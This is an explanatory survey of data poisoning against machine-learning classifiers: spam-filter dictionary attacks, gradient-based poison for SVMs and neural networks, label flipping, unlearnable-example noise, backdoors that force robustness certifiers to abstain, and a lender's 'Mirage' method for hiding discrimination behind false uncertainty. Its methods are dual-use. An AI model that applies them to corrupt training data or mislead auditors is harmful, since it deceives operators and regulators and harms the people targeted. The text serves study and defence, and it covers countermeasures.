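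Success rates vary considerably between experiments. In the original experiment, Nelson and colleagues put 300 attack messages into an inbox of 5,000. (They call this 16% of the original training set, but it is 6%.) With 30% of the words guessed, the attack changed the verdict for 60% of the 20 targets. With half the words guessed and only 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. Nelson later repeated the experiment with inboxes of 10,000 and found that 101 attack messages were enough to misclassify over 90%. He had made two changes: the attacker now knew exactly half of each target's words, instead of having a 50% chance of guessing each one, and targets had to contain more than 100 tokens. Those changes seem rather small to explain such a large difference, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

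Nelson also dropped the assumption that attack mail is always labelled as spam. In his pseudospam attack, the spammer sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under the same kind of header as his later advertisements. If users label these messages as legitimate, the filter learns to associate the header with legitimate mail. When the spammer controlled about 1% of the training set, SpamBayes marked less than 20% of his later spam as spam, compared with about 90% before the attack. Nelson considers this attack less plausible than the others because it depends on users mislabelling mail they never asked for.

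### Why adding a word never costs the attacker anything

The dictionary and focused attacks are both solutions to one problem. The attacker chooses the words of an attack message a, and wants the next legitimate message m to get the highest possible spam score on average:

maximise E[I_a(m)], with m drawn from p

Here I_a is the score SpamBayes gives after training on a, and p represents what the attacker knows about the next message, as a probability for each word.

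Suppose he has already decided how many messages to send and is wondering whether to include "budget". Including it raises the score of "budget" and leaves every other word's score unchanged, because each score depends only on that word's own counts and the total numbers of spam and ham messages. If "budget" doesn't occur in the next legitimate message, the message's score is unaffected. If it does occur, the product u goes up. The derivative of S with respect to u is

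(−ln u)^(n−1) / (n−1)!

which is never negative when u is between 0 and 1, so S cannot fall. By the same reasoning H cannot rise. The message's score, (1 + S − H)/2, therefore goes up or stays the same.

This holds for every word, whatever the attacker believes about the next message. If nothing limits the size of his emails, he should include every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation. An attacker who knows exactly which words the target message contains can leave out all the others, since they have no effect on its score. His emails can then be much shorter, but they are no more effective against that target.

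In his dissertation, Nelson shows that the proof is strictly valid only for a simplified SpamBayes that uses every word in a message. The real filter ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so raising a word's score can remove it from the calculation. For example, a message with two informative words, scoring 0.02 and 0.3, has an overall score of 0.046. If an attack raises the 0.3 to 0.5, SpamBayes drops that word and the overall score falls to 0.020, which is slightly better for the victim. Nelson thinks a real attacker could not feasibly work out which words to omit for this reason.

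The other exception occurs when there is far more spam than ham. SpamBayes scores words as though the two were equally common, so in extreme cases adding a word to an attack message can lower that word's score. With the default settings, this requires more than seven times as much spam as ham for one attack message, and more than 307 times as much for 101 attack messages. None of Nelson's experiments came close to the required ratio.

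A limit on message length would make the choice of words harder. Rare words are the easiest to turn into evidence of spam, but also the least likely to appear in the victim's next message. Nelson and colleagues expected that an attacker could calculate the best compromise from word frequencies in the victim's mail, but left that calculation to future work.

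## Finding the training examples that do most damage

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so an attacker can poison it without much calculation. But most classifiers adjust all their weights together. An example that makes the toy filter treat "meeting" as a sign of spam also changes its weight for "prize", so the attacker has to predict the combined effect. Researchers therefore treat the choice of poison as an optimisation problem.

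### A problem inside a problem

The attacker chooses the poison first, and the victim then trains on it. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, express this as two linked problems. In slightly simplified notation:

maximise L(V, ŵ) by choosing P

where ŵ is the w that minimises J(T ∪ P, w)

P is the set of poisoned examples, which the attacker picks from those he can produce. T is the rest of the training data, and T ∪ P is all of it. The letter w stands for the classifier's weights, such as the 1.5 and −1 in the toy filter, and ŵ for the weights the victim ends up with. Training minimises J, the loss plus any penalty for complicated rules. V is a set of correctly labelled examples the attacker keeps to measure the damage, and L is the poisoned classifier's loss on them.

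The first line is the attacker's aim, which is to make the classifier do as badly as possible on ordinary inputs. The attacker can't see the inputs that the classifier will receive later, so V stands in for them. The second line is ordinary training. If the attacker doesn't know the victim's training data, he can use similar data of his own as T.

To cause particular mistakes, an attacker can relabel V with the wrong answers he wants and then minimise the loss instead of maximising it. The same formula therefore covers model skewing, including attacks on a single class or subgroup.

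P affects the first line only through ŵ, so the attacker can't find out how much damage a set of examples does without training a classifier on it.

### Label flipping on eight messages

Label flipping is the simplest case, because the attacker only has to choose which labels to change. Suppose a filter counts how often "prize" occurs in each message. It averages the counts for legitimate mail and for spam, and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. The training data has four legitimate messages, with counts of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and four spam messages, with counts of 4, 5, 6 and 10. The attacker can flip one label.

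| Message flipped | "Legitimate" average | "Spam" average | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 6.25 | 3.63 |
| Legitimate, count 2 | 0.67 | 5.40 | 3.03 |
| Spam, count 4 | 1.60 | 7.00 | 4.30 |
| Spam, count 5 | 1.80 | 6.67 | 4.23 |
| Spam, count 6 | 2.00 | 6.33 | 4.17 |
| Spam, count 10 | 2.80 | 5.00 | 3.90 |

The unpoisoned filter blocks every message with four or more "prizes". Flipping the label of the most blatant spam, with a count of 10, changes no verdicts, because it raises the legitimate average a lot but also lowers the spam average, and the two effects largely cancel out. Flipping the label of the spam message with a count of 4, 5 or 6 pushes the boundary past 4, which lets through all spam with exactly four "prizes". Flipping the label of any legitimate message also changes no verdicts, because the boundary stays between 3 and 4.

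If the attacker can flip two labels, he has 28 pairs to choose from. Only flipping the 4 and the 5 pushes the boundary past 5. He can find this pair by trying all 28, but trying every combination soon becomes impossible as the numbers of labels and flips grow. There are more than 10^23 ways to choose ten labels out of 1,000, and he would have to train a classifier for each.

### One bad digit: the attack on support vector machines

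If the attacker can also change an example's content, he can start with any poisoned example, work out which small change would increase the victim's loss fastest, make that change and repeat. The direction of fastest increase is called the gradient. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to calculate it for the support vector machine (SVM), then a very popular type of classifier.

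An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, and pays a penalty for examples inside the gap or on the wrong side. Its score for an input x is

f(x) = Σ α_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b

The label y_j is +1 or −1, K measures how similar two examples are, and b shifts the boundary. The weight α_j determines how much training example j influences the boundary. It is zero for examples on their own side and outside the gap, between zero and a fixed maximum for examples on the edge of the gap, and at the maximum for those inside the gap or on the wrong side.

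The attacker copies an example from the class he wants to damage, gives it the other class's label, and adds it to the training data as the poison point x_c. He measures the damage as

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

summed over his validation examples. This penalises examples that the SVM gets wrong, or gets right only narrowly.

Moving x_c a little changes f in two ways. It changes the similarity between x_c and each validation example, which is easy to calculate. It also changes the SVM's other weights, but retraining the SVM to measure the effect of each possible move would take too long. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, so the attacker would need 784 retrainings to choose one small step.

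Biggio and colleagues avoid this by using conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. Each example on the edge of the gap has y_i f(x_i) = 1, and the sum of all the α_j y_j is zero. Both conditions must still hold after x_c moves slightly, provided that no example enters or leaves the edge. The changes in the weights must therefore satisfy

Q·∂α + y·∂b = −α_c·∂q

y·∂α = 0

Here ∂α and ∂b are the unknown changes in the edge examples' weights and in b. Q contains the similarities between the edge examples, y contains their labels, ∂q is the change in their similarity to the poison point, and α_c is the poison point's weight. Q and q also include the signs of the labels. The equations are linear, and solving them gives the gradient without retraining. The attacker moves x_c one small step in that direction, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

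The equations also show that the attack can get stuck if the poison point lands far enough onto the side that matches its false label, because α_c is then zero and moving the point slightly has no effect. Even if it doesn't get stuck this way, the attack may find only a local maximum, where every small move makes the poison less damaging although a more damaging example exists elsewhere.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained SVMs on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. It did much more damage than the mislabelled image it started from. A 7 labelled as a 1 visibly lost some of its bend and began to look like a 1, so the final image was a confusing digit rather than random noise.

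These runs show the attack under favorable conditions. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of the experiment, explains that the researchers ran the attack five times from different starting points and kept the best result. The attacker also knew all the training data, and one image has more influence in a training set of 100 than in one of 60,000. When the researchers added more poison and averaged over many runs, the error rose steadily with the poisoning rate but varied a lot from run to run.

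### Why neural networks were harder

Biggio and colleagues' method relies on the SVM reaching an exact optimum. Training an SVM or a logistic regression model is a convex problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. A neural network has many such solutions of varying quality, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches any of them exactly. The optimality conditions that the attacker differentiates then hold only roughly, and the resulting gradient may be wrong.

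The calculation is also hard to run on large classifiers. For a classifier with p weights, the general version uses a p × p table describing how the weights affect one another. Its memory use grows with p² and its running time with p³. For a small network with 1.6 million weights, the table would have about 2.6 trillion entries and fill roughly ten terabytes. Attackers can avoid storing the table, but they still need to train the network almost to an exact optimum each time they change the poisoned examples.

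The attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues trains the model for a limited number of steps instead of finding the exact optimum. It then retraces those steps backwards, adding up how a change in the poison would have altered each one. It recalculates the earlier weights as it goes, so it doesn't have to store them.

They tried this on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words. Each training set contained 100 emails, plus up to 20 poisoned ones. With about 15% of the data poisoned, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden units. Poison designed for one linear classifier worked almost as well on the other and noticeably harmed the network, but poison designed for the network had less effect on the linear classifiers. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the victim uses may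 therefore do better to assume a simple one.

In another test, poisoned images almost doubled the error rate of a logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, even though they made up less than 6% of the training data. Random label flips did far less damage.

These are tiny training sets. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that larger ones seem harder to poison, and that some earlier attacks did not work on neural networks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) still described existing attacks as "relatively ineffective" against modern models.

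### Building poison from malicious gradients

Networks learn by taking many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Sometimes several organisations train a model together, each calculating gradients on its own data and sending only those to a central server. A single dishonest participant can ruin the model, because it can send any numbers it likes instead of real gradients. An attacker who can only contribute training examples has less freedom, because the victim calculates the gradients. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked whether poisoned examples could do the same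 harm.

The attacker first calculates a malicious gradient, then searches for images that produce a similar one. Researchers had already used this technique, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct people's private training images from the gradients they sent. Those gradients came from real images, so a matching image certainly existed. A malicious gradient may have no matching image, because a small colour image contains only 3,072 numbers, while the gradient in this experiment had 1.6 million, one for each of the network's weights.

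The researchers inverted three kinds of malicious gradient. Gradient Ascent makes the average gradient point the opposite way, so that training increases the loss. Orthogonal Gradient makes it point at a right angle to the honest direction, which should stop progress. The third, Little is Enough, starts from the average honest gradient, g, and shifts every component by a multiple of its usual variation, σ:

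malicious gradient = g − zσ

The attacker picks the z that shifts the victim's calculation furthest, then searches for poison images whose average gradient g_p minimizes ‖g_p − g + zσ‖².

The victim models learned to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten categories, such as cats and lorries, so random guessing is about 10% accurate. Most experiments used a small convolutional network, a standard design for images. It reached about 67% accuracy when trained without poison.

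| How the victim trained | Poisoning rate | Result of poisoning with images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, plain steps | 1% | With Little is Enough, training collapsed in three of four runs |
| Convolutional network, plain steps, outlying gradients removed | 5% | With Little is Enough, accuracy fell drastically |
| Convolutional network, Adam | 20% | Best accuracy still 61–63%, but reached much later |
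| Small vision transformer, Adam | High | Gradient Ascent and Orthogonal Gradient made it useless |

The formula above is the update rule for stochastic gradient descent. Adam is a widely used alternative that rescales the gradients, so an unusually large one changes the weights less. With Adam and 20% poison from the Gradient Ascent attack, the convolutional network needed 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, instead of four. Delays like this could be expensive for someone training a large model. Poisoned images were clearly less effective than sending gradients directly, which reduced the same network to guessing at a poisoning rate of 1%, even with Adam.

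The filter in the second row, MultiKrum, keeps the gradients that lie close to one another and discards the rest. The researchers set it to tolerate 10% bad gradients. It still accepted over 90% of the Little is Enough images, whose small shifts are designed to get past such filters. It rejected nearly all the Gradient Ascent images at poisoning rates of up to 10%, and on the whole it made the network more robust.

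The 1% result depends on an unusually powerful attacker, who knows the network's weights at every step and how the victim will update them. The attacker doesn't see the honest examples in each batch, but has similar data of his own. Most importantly, he makes new poison for every batch. To do the same, a spammer would have to read the filter's weights and send new messages thousands of times during training. Someone who adds a fixed 1% of poison to a dataset before training has far less control, and the experiment doesn't show that he could make a network useless.

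The images needed valid pixel values and labels but didn't have to look like real pictures. The attack was weaker when the researchers required the images to stay close to real ones. Saving copies of the network during training and keeping the most accurate one also limited the damage. Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions impractical "for now".

### Flipping labels again at every pass

An attacker with similar access may need only to flip labels, leaving the examples themselves unchanged. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this attack on binary logistic regression, with labels 0 and 1. The attacker controls a fraction k of the training data and may flip at most a fraction b of the labels in that portion. He sees the model's weights and everyone else's data, and he chooses again which labels to flip on every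 pass through the data.

On each pass, he wants the poisoned gradient to agree as little as possible with the honest one. In logistic regression this is easy to calculate, because an example with features x and label y contributes

(score − y)·x

to the gradient. Changing the label from 0 to 1 simply subtracts x. The attacker calculates a number s for each of his examples, the product of x with the direction in which honest training would move the weights. He then has to make the sum of s·y over his examples as small as possible. If he may flip every label he controls, the answer is to use label 1 wherever s is negative and label 0 everywhere else.

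When the attacker has a smaller budget, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi have him relabel the examples with the smallest values of s. This isn't always the best choice on each pass, although they claim to prove that it is. Suppose he controls two examples, one with s = −0.1 and label 0, the other with s = 5 and label 1, and he can flip one of them. Under their rule he flips the first, which lowers the sum by 0.1, but flipping the second would lower it by 5. Their experiments with small budgets may therefore underestimate what the attacker could do.

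The attack kept the classifier's accuracy at chance when the attacker controlled less than 25% of the data and flipped only some of those labels, but it did not drastically affect the classifier when the attacker controlled less than about 10%. For a given number of flips, controlling many examples and flipping a few did more damage than controlling few and flipping most, presumably because a larger pool contains more examples that do damage when flipped.

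The researchers describe this as the first evidence that label flipping alone can make a model unusable, but they tested only logistic regression. They suggest that larger models could be more vulnerable. The attacker also needs the training software to accept changed labels on every pass. Spammers can click "Not Spam" on many messages, but they normally can't inspect the filter's weights and change those clicks during a training run.

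### Unlearnable examples

Sometimes the owner of the data poisons it. A photographer or a company may want people to see its pictures but not train models on them. Before publishing the pictures, the owner can add faint noise to each one so that a network trained on them performs badly on unaltered pictures. Researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples. The labels stay correct, and the noise is limited to keep it hard to see. A limit of 8/255, for example, means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

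This is availability poisoning, although the "victim" here may be using the pictures without permission. The attackers in the previous two sections can add conspicuous examples, but the owner has to keep his pictures presentable.

An early method, error-minimising noise, seems to do the opposite of what the two-level formula recommends. As Zhe and Sakuma (2025) explain in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, the owner trains a network of his own and adjusts the noise to make its training loss as small as possible:

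minimise Σ ℓ(y, f(x + δ)) over both the network f and the noise δ

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. In logistic regression, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the gap between its label and its score, so an example with label 1 has a fiftieth of the effect at a score of 0.99 that it would have at 0.5. If the noise makes every picture easy to classify, the loss soon approaches zero, and little error remains to drive learning about what the pictures show.

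Another explanation is that the noise provides a shortcut. Suppose every cat picture in the training set has one faint pattern and every dog picture has a different one. The network can label them all by recognising the patterns, which is easier than learning what cats and dogs look like. Normal pictures lack the patterns, so the network does badly on them.

Experiments support this explanation. One method creates artificial patterns that a straight boundary can separate, without training a network to design them. When Zhe and Sakuma added these patterns to all of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a standard network, was only 19.1% accurate on normal pictures, compared with 94.1% for a network trained on clean pictures. Error-minimising noise gave almost the same result, 19.2%. The artificial patterns should have failed if such noise worked only by exploiting the details of a particular network.

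### When some of the pictures are clean

A shortcut is much less useful if it works for only some of the training pictures. To classify the clean ones, the network has to learn what they show, and it can use that knowledge on new pictures too. Zhe and Sakuma measured how quickly the protection disappears as the share of clean pictures grows. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures.

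| Share of training pictures with noise | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Separable patterns | 92.8% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Parameter Matching Attack | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

With the first two methods, accuracy rose from about 19% to around 90% when a fifth of the pictures were clean. Anyone who mixes the owner's pictures with clean ones from elsewhere can therefore train an accurate classifier despite the protection.

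Zhe and Sakuma blame a conflict in the two-level problem. The owner wants a high loss on normal pictures, but the trainer is reducing the loss on the normal pictures now in the training set. In their Parameter Matching Attack, the owner instead starts by training a bad network, the destination model, on a mix of his own pictures with random wrong labels and some clean, correctly labelled pictures. He then restores the correct labels and looks for noise that makes training end up at nearly the same weights, so that the noise has much the same effect as label flipping.

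Running a complete training for every adjustment would take too long, so the owner trains two networks side by side. One learns from the wrongly labelled pictures and the other from the noisy ones. After each step, he adjusts the noise to reduce

‖w_bad − w_noisy‖² / ‖w_bad − w_bad,previous‖²

The numerator is the distance between the two networks' weights. The denominator is the distance the bad network has just moved. Dividing by it keeps the measure useful later in training, when the steps become smaller.

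The owner doesn't need to know which clean pictures the trainer will add or which network he will use. In these tests, the owner designed the noise on a simple three-layer network, using other pictures of the same kind in place of the trainer's clean ones. The noise still worked on four larger networks, whose accuracy fell to between 55% and 63% when 80% of the pictures were noisy.

However, the attack needs noise of up to 25/255, about a tenth of the full brightness range. At 8/255, ResNet-18 remained 90.9% accurate even when 80% of the pictures were noisy. The attack also did little when 20% of the pictures were noisy, leaving accuracy at 88.4%. Zhe and Sakuma claim a drop of more than 30%, but at a 40% poisoning rate, accuracy fell by 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points on their four image datasets.

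They argue that 40% is a reasonable requirement, because a trainer who wanted to dilute the noisy pictures further would have to find more clean pictures than the owner published. That may be true of a company with a large specialised collection, but a photographer whose work makes up a tiny part of a dataset from the open web cannot protect it this way.

### Countermeasures

Trainers can also try to weaken the noise. Many already alter their pictures during training for other reasons, such as by covering part of each one or blending two together (Mixup). Adversarial training adds the small changes that confuse the network most and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Orthogonal projection targets shortcuts by preventing the network from relying on the features that predict the labels most easily. Zhe and Sakuma tested these defenses against their own attack on CIFAR-10, again measuring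 accuracy on normal pictures.

| Countermeasure | 80% of pictures noisy | All pictures noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 19.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training | 63.4% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal projection | 47.2% | 20.6% |

Adversarial training helped most when all the pictures were noisy, but the resulting network was still wrong more than half the time. Orthogonal projection made the network less accurate when some pictures were clean. This may be because the Parameter Matching Attack doesn't depend on a simple shortcut, so the projection may have removed useful features instead.

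A trainer who keeps track of where his pictures came from can do better by training a separate network on each source and testing it on clean pictures. A network trained only on noisy pictures does very badly, so he can identify the source and discard it. This method detected every poisoned source in Zhe and Sakuma's tests. It needs extra computing time and test pictures that the trainer can trust. A trainer who discards the noisy pictures has still done what their owner wanted, though.

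### Watermarks for people with permission

Noise affects authorised users as well as unauthorised ones. A laboratory with permission to use a dataset might train on it for weeks before realising that something is wrong. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proposes a hidden mark that shows authorised users which data contains poison.

They imagine a company, Alice, that publishes dash-cam pictures for research on self-driving cars and adds noise to stop unlicensed training. A laboratory, Bob, registers with Alice and receives a secret key. Bob can use the key to check for the watermark and then run a program from Alice that removes the noise. Chad, who downloads the pictures without permission, gets neither the key nor the program.

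The key is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in a picture. Bob multiplies each colour value by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. Suppose, for example, that the key consists of random +1s and −1s. In an unmarked picture with d values, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum of roughly √d. To add the watermark, Alice changes q of the values by a small amount ε, raising those where the key has +1 and lowering those where it has −1. Together, these changes increase Bob's sum by qε. He can recognise the watermark reliably if qε is well above √d, so q has to be of the order of √d/ε.

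If Alice designs the noise and the watermark together, she can put them on separate values and leave the noisy values out of the key. The leftover sum is then only about √q, and a watermark on the order of 1/ε² values is enough. For CIFAR-10 pictures with ε = 8/255, these formulas give about 1,770 and 1,020 of the 3,072 values. These numbers are rough guides because the formulas leave out constant factors.

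Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on unlearnable CIFAR-10 pictures with ResNet-18. They measured detection as the chance that a watermarked picture gets a higher sum than a clean one, so 50% is guesswork. When they added the watermark on top of existing noise, detection was 78% with 500 marked values and 99.9% with 2,000. The network remained about 10% accurate, so the watermark did not interfere with the poison. When they designed the watermark and noise together, detection was 99.3% with 500 values. But with 2,500 values, the network's accuracy rose from about 10% to 89%, because too few values were left for the noise.

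The watermark doesn't make the noise harder to defeat. Chad can still try adversarial training or mix in clean data. Zhu and colleagues point out that detection will fail if he tampers with the pictures, but he doesn't need detection, only pictures he can train on. The scheme also doesn't help an honest user who downloads the pictures without registering, because that person has no key. A plain notice beside the download link would be a better warning.

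## Making a classifier unsure

Poisoned data can do harm even when the classifier's most likely answer stays right. Suppose poisoning raises a filter's spam score for a client's invoice from 0.02 to 0.3. The filter still rates the invoice as more likely legitimate than spam, so its accuracy would not change. But if the operator lets the filter decide only when the score is at most 0.15 or above 0.9, the invoice now goes to the fallback.

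### What the fallback has to carry

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides without its fallback. A system that abstains on 2% of cases has 98% coverage. If it handles 100,000 cases a day, people have to review 2,000 of them. If poisoning raises abstention to 20%, coverage falls only to 80%, but the number of reviews rises tenfold, to 20,000. At 400 cases per reviewer per day, the operator needs 50 reviewers instead of five. With only the original five, the backlog grows by 18,000 cases a day.

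Operators often accept lower coverage in exchange for higher accuracy on the cases the classifier decides. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), examines this trade-off. An attacker who lowers coverage may leave that accuracy unchanged or improve it, so an operator who monitors only that accuracy gets no warning.

Not every fallback is a person. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish fallbacks that keep the system answering, but less well, from those that cause delay, expense or a refusal. A simpler model or a set of handwritten rules belongs to the first group. The quality of the whole system is then

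u_total = (1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback

where a is the abstention rate and u is the average quality of each part. If the classifier is right about 98% of the cases it decides and the rules are right about 80% of theirs, the system makes about 2,400 mistakes a day at 2% abstention and 5,600 at 20%.

When the fallback is expensive but accurate, the average cost of a case is

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback

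The classifier examines every case before the fallback does, so when it abstains, the fallback's time is added to its own. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a classifier. If the classifier takes 1 unit of time per case and a person takes 1,000, raising the share of cases sent to people from 2% to 20% raises the average time per case from 21 units to 201. The actual increase may be smaller, because many of the extra cases in a poisoned system are easy for people, who may clear them quickly.

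### Doubt can take less poison than error

Suppose the training data contains 90 identical messages from a bank, all labelled legitimate, and an attacker adds k copies labelled spam. If the classifier can score these messages without affecting any others, the usual loss for logistic regression on them is

−k·ln(s) − 90·ln(1 − s)

where s is the spam score. This is smallest when s = k/(90 + k), the share of the copies that have the spam label. Sixteen false copies are enough to raise the score above 0.15 and make the filter unsure. To raise it above 0.9, so that the filter blocks the bank's mail, the attacker needs 811.

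The ratio will vary because real messages differ and changing the score of one usually changes the scores of others. It also depends on the cut-offs. Outright errors are much easier to cause if the operator blocks everything above 0.5.

### Attacking a robustness certifier

Some systems abstain for a reason other than a low confidence score. Lorenz and colleagues studied systems with a robustness certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could alter the classifier's answer. Operators can use one to protect against evasion. In symbols,

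C(x) = 1 if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), and 0 otherwise

S(x) contains every permitted alteration of the input x. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, it usually contains every version in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε. If the certifier can't find a proof, the system abstains.

For example, the toy filter from earlier computes z = 1.5p − m − 0.5. Suppose a spammer can change the number of "prizes" and the number of "meetings" by at most one each. A message with four "prizes" and no "meetings" has z = 5.5. The spammer can reduce this only to 3, which still means spam, so the certifier approves the verdict. A message with two "prizes" and one "meeting" has z = 1.5, but the spammer can reduce it to −1, so the filter abstains even though its spam verdict is right.

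For a neural network, the certifier calculates upper and lower bounds on the output of each layer in turn. It approves the answer if the lower bound on the predicted class's score is higher than the upper bound on every other class's score. The bounds are usually too wide, so the certifier rejects some answers that no permitted change could alter. It checks only whether an answer is stable, so it can approve a wrong one.

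The attacker plants a backdoor by adding a white 4 × 4 pixel square to the corner of ordinary images, giving these images random labels and putting them in the training data. The network can't learn a stable answer for images with the square, so its class scores end up close together and the certifier finds no proof. Lorenz and colleagues tried this on the MNIST digits with 1% poison and ε = 0.02.

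| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, images without the square | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Certified, images without the square | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy, images with the square | 98.2% | 29.3% |
| Certified, images with the square | 88.3% | 15.6% |

In a test of different poisoning rates under the same conditions, the certified share of marked images fell to 8.9% with 0.5% poison and 3.5% with 1%. It is not obvious why the two results for 1% differ, but the system would abstain on most marked images in either case.

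The largest fall in the certified share, up to 95 percentage points, comes from a stronger attack in which the attacker trains the network himself and supplies it to the victim, although the paper's abstract attributes it to 1% poison. He adds a term to the loss that penalises the network whenever the certifier could still approve the right answer for a marked image. With ε = 0.05, the certified share of marked images fell from 94.8% to zero, while accuracy on them stayed at 98.6%, so the attack made the classifier unsure but rarely wrong. The attacker who could only add data reduced the certified share by about 85 points, and his poison also made most of the answers wrong.

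Adding data didn't always make the system abstain. Some of the attacked networks had been trained with a method designed to make them easier to certify. On average, these networks classified only 8.8% of marked digits correctly, slightly worse than guessing. With ε = 0.05, the certifier still approved 93.6% of their answers, so the system would have acted on many wrong ones. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this training method makes a network give a stable answer even when the labels are meaningless.

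The attack also worked on German traffic signs, but the certifier was of limited use there even without an attack. With ε = 0.005, it certified less than half of an ordinary network's answers on signs without a marker. The attack reduced the certified share of marked signs from 47.3% to 13.1%. For a larger network, the certified share was only 20% on unmarked signs and 10% on marked ones. A car that used this network and asked its driver about every uncertified sign would ask about four in five unmarked signs.

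The attack affects only inputs with the marker, so it is a backdoor that affects availability, not availability poisoning. The extra load on the fallback depends on how many marked inputs the attacker can deliver. Based on the figures in the table, a poisoned system that receives 100,000 images a day would refer 13,400 to the fallback if none had the marker, and about 20,500 if a tenth did.

Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that trains a malware detector on public data. The attacker uses an inconspicuous piece of code as the marker and hides it in a library that many apps share. Those apps then fail certification, and the staff who have to check them by hand can't keep up, which delays new apps and updates. The attacker doesn't have to submit all the apps, because honest developers unknowingly include the marker in theirs.

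Existing defences against backdoors did little. Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection look for markers that push inputs towards one particular class, which this marker doesn't do. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then retrains the network, raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6% to 38.0% at best. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. In the earlier example, this would take 250 reviewers, as many as the operator would need without a classifier.

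### When the model's owner wants it to be unsure

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that doesn't want certain customers but would get into trouble for rejecting them. Instead, the lender reports that its model is "uncertain" about them and puts them through slow reviews and extra paperwork until they give up, so the regulator sees few rejections.

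The researchers' method, Mirage, lets the lender train this uncertainty into the model. It trains normally on everyone outside the chosen group. For people in the group, it trains the model to give these probabilities:

true label: ε + (1 − ε)/C

every other label: (1 − ε)/C

C is the number of labels, and ε now measures how strongly the model should favour the true one. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The true label is still the more likely one, so the model's accuracy doesn't fall, but if the lender reviews every case with confidence below 0.8, it will review nearly everyone in the group.

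In one experiment, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The attack targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Mirage lowered the model's confidence for this group. Accuracy hardly changed, either for the group (93.6% before, 93.7% after) or overall (91.7% before, 91.8% after), so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

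Calibration can expose the trick. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. To measure this, an auditor sorts the answers into bands by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total.

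Suppose a model judges 1,000 applicants. It is 95% confident about 900 of them and right about 855, and it is 60% confident about the other 100 and right about 60, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The lender then uses Mirage to lower the model's confidence to 60% for 100 people from the 95% band, 95 of whom it still judges correctly. The 60% band now contains 200 people, and the model is right about 155 of them, or 77.5%. That is 17.5 percentage points above its confidence, so the ECE rises to 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.035. Overall accuracy remains 91.5%. In the credit experiment, Mirage raised the ECE from 0.009 to 0.029 and left a gap of 11 percentage points between accuracy and confidence in the band it targeted.

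The lender could defeat this test by inventing confidence scores, and it may refuse to let the auditor inspect its model. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The lender commits to a model and proves that its answers on the auditor's reference data come from that model. It then proves that the gap in every confidence band is below an agreed limit. In the credit experiment, the proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant. For a network that predicts people's ages from photographs, the estimated time was 333 seconds per picture, so checking 1,000 pictures one after another would take almost four days.

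The test can miss Mirage if the reference data contains too few people from the targeted group. A lender can also make Mirage harder to detect by choosing a larger ε, but then the lender has more trouble separating the group from everyone else. An honest lender's model may also be badly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of fraud.

In Mirage, the owner changes the loss but not the examples or labels, so it is not data poisoning. Rabanser and colleagues say that flipping labels or adding noise to the data could have similar effects but would be harder to tune and might reduce accuracy.

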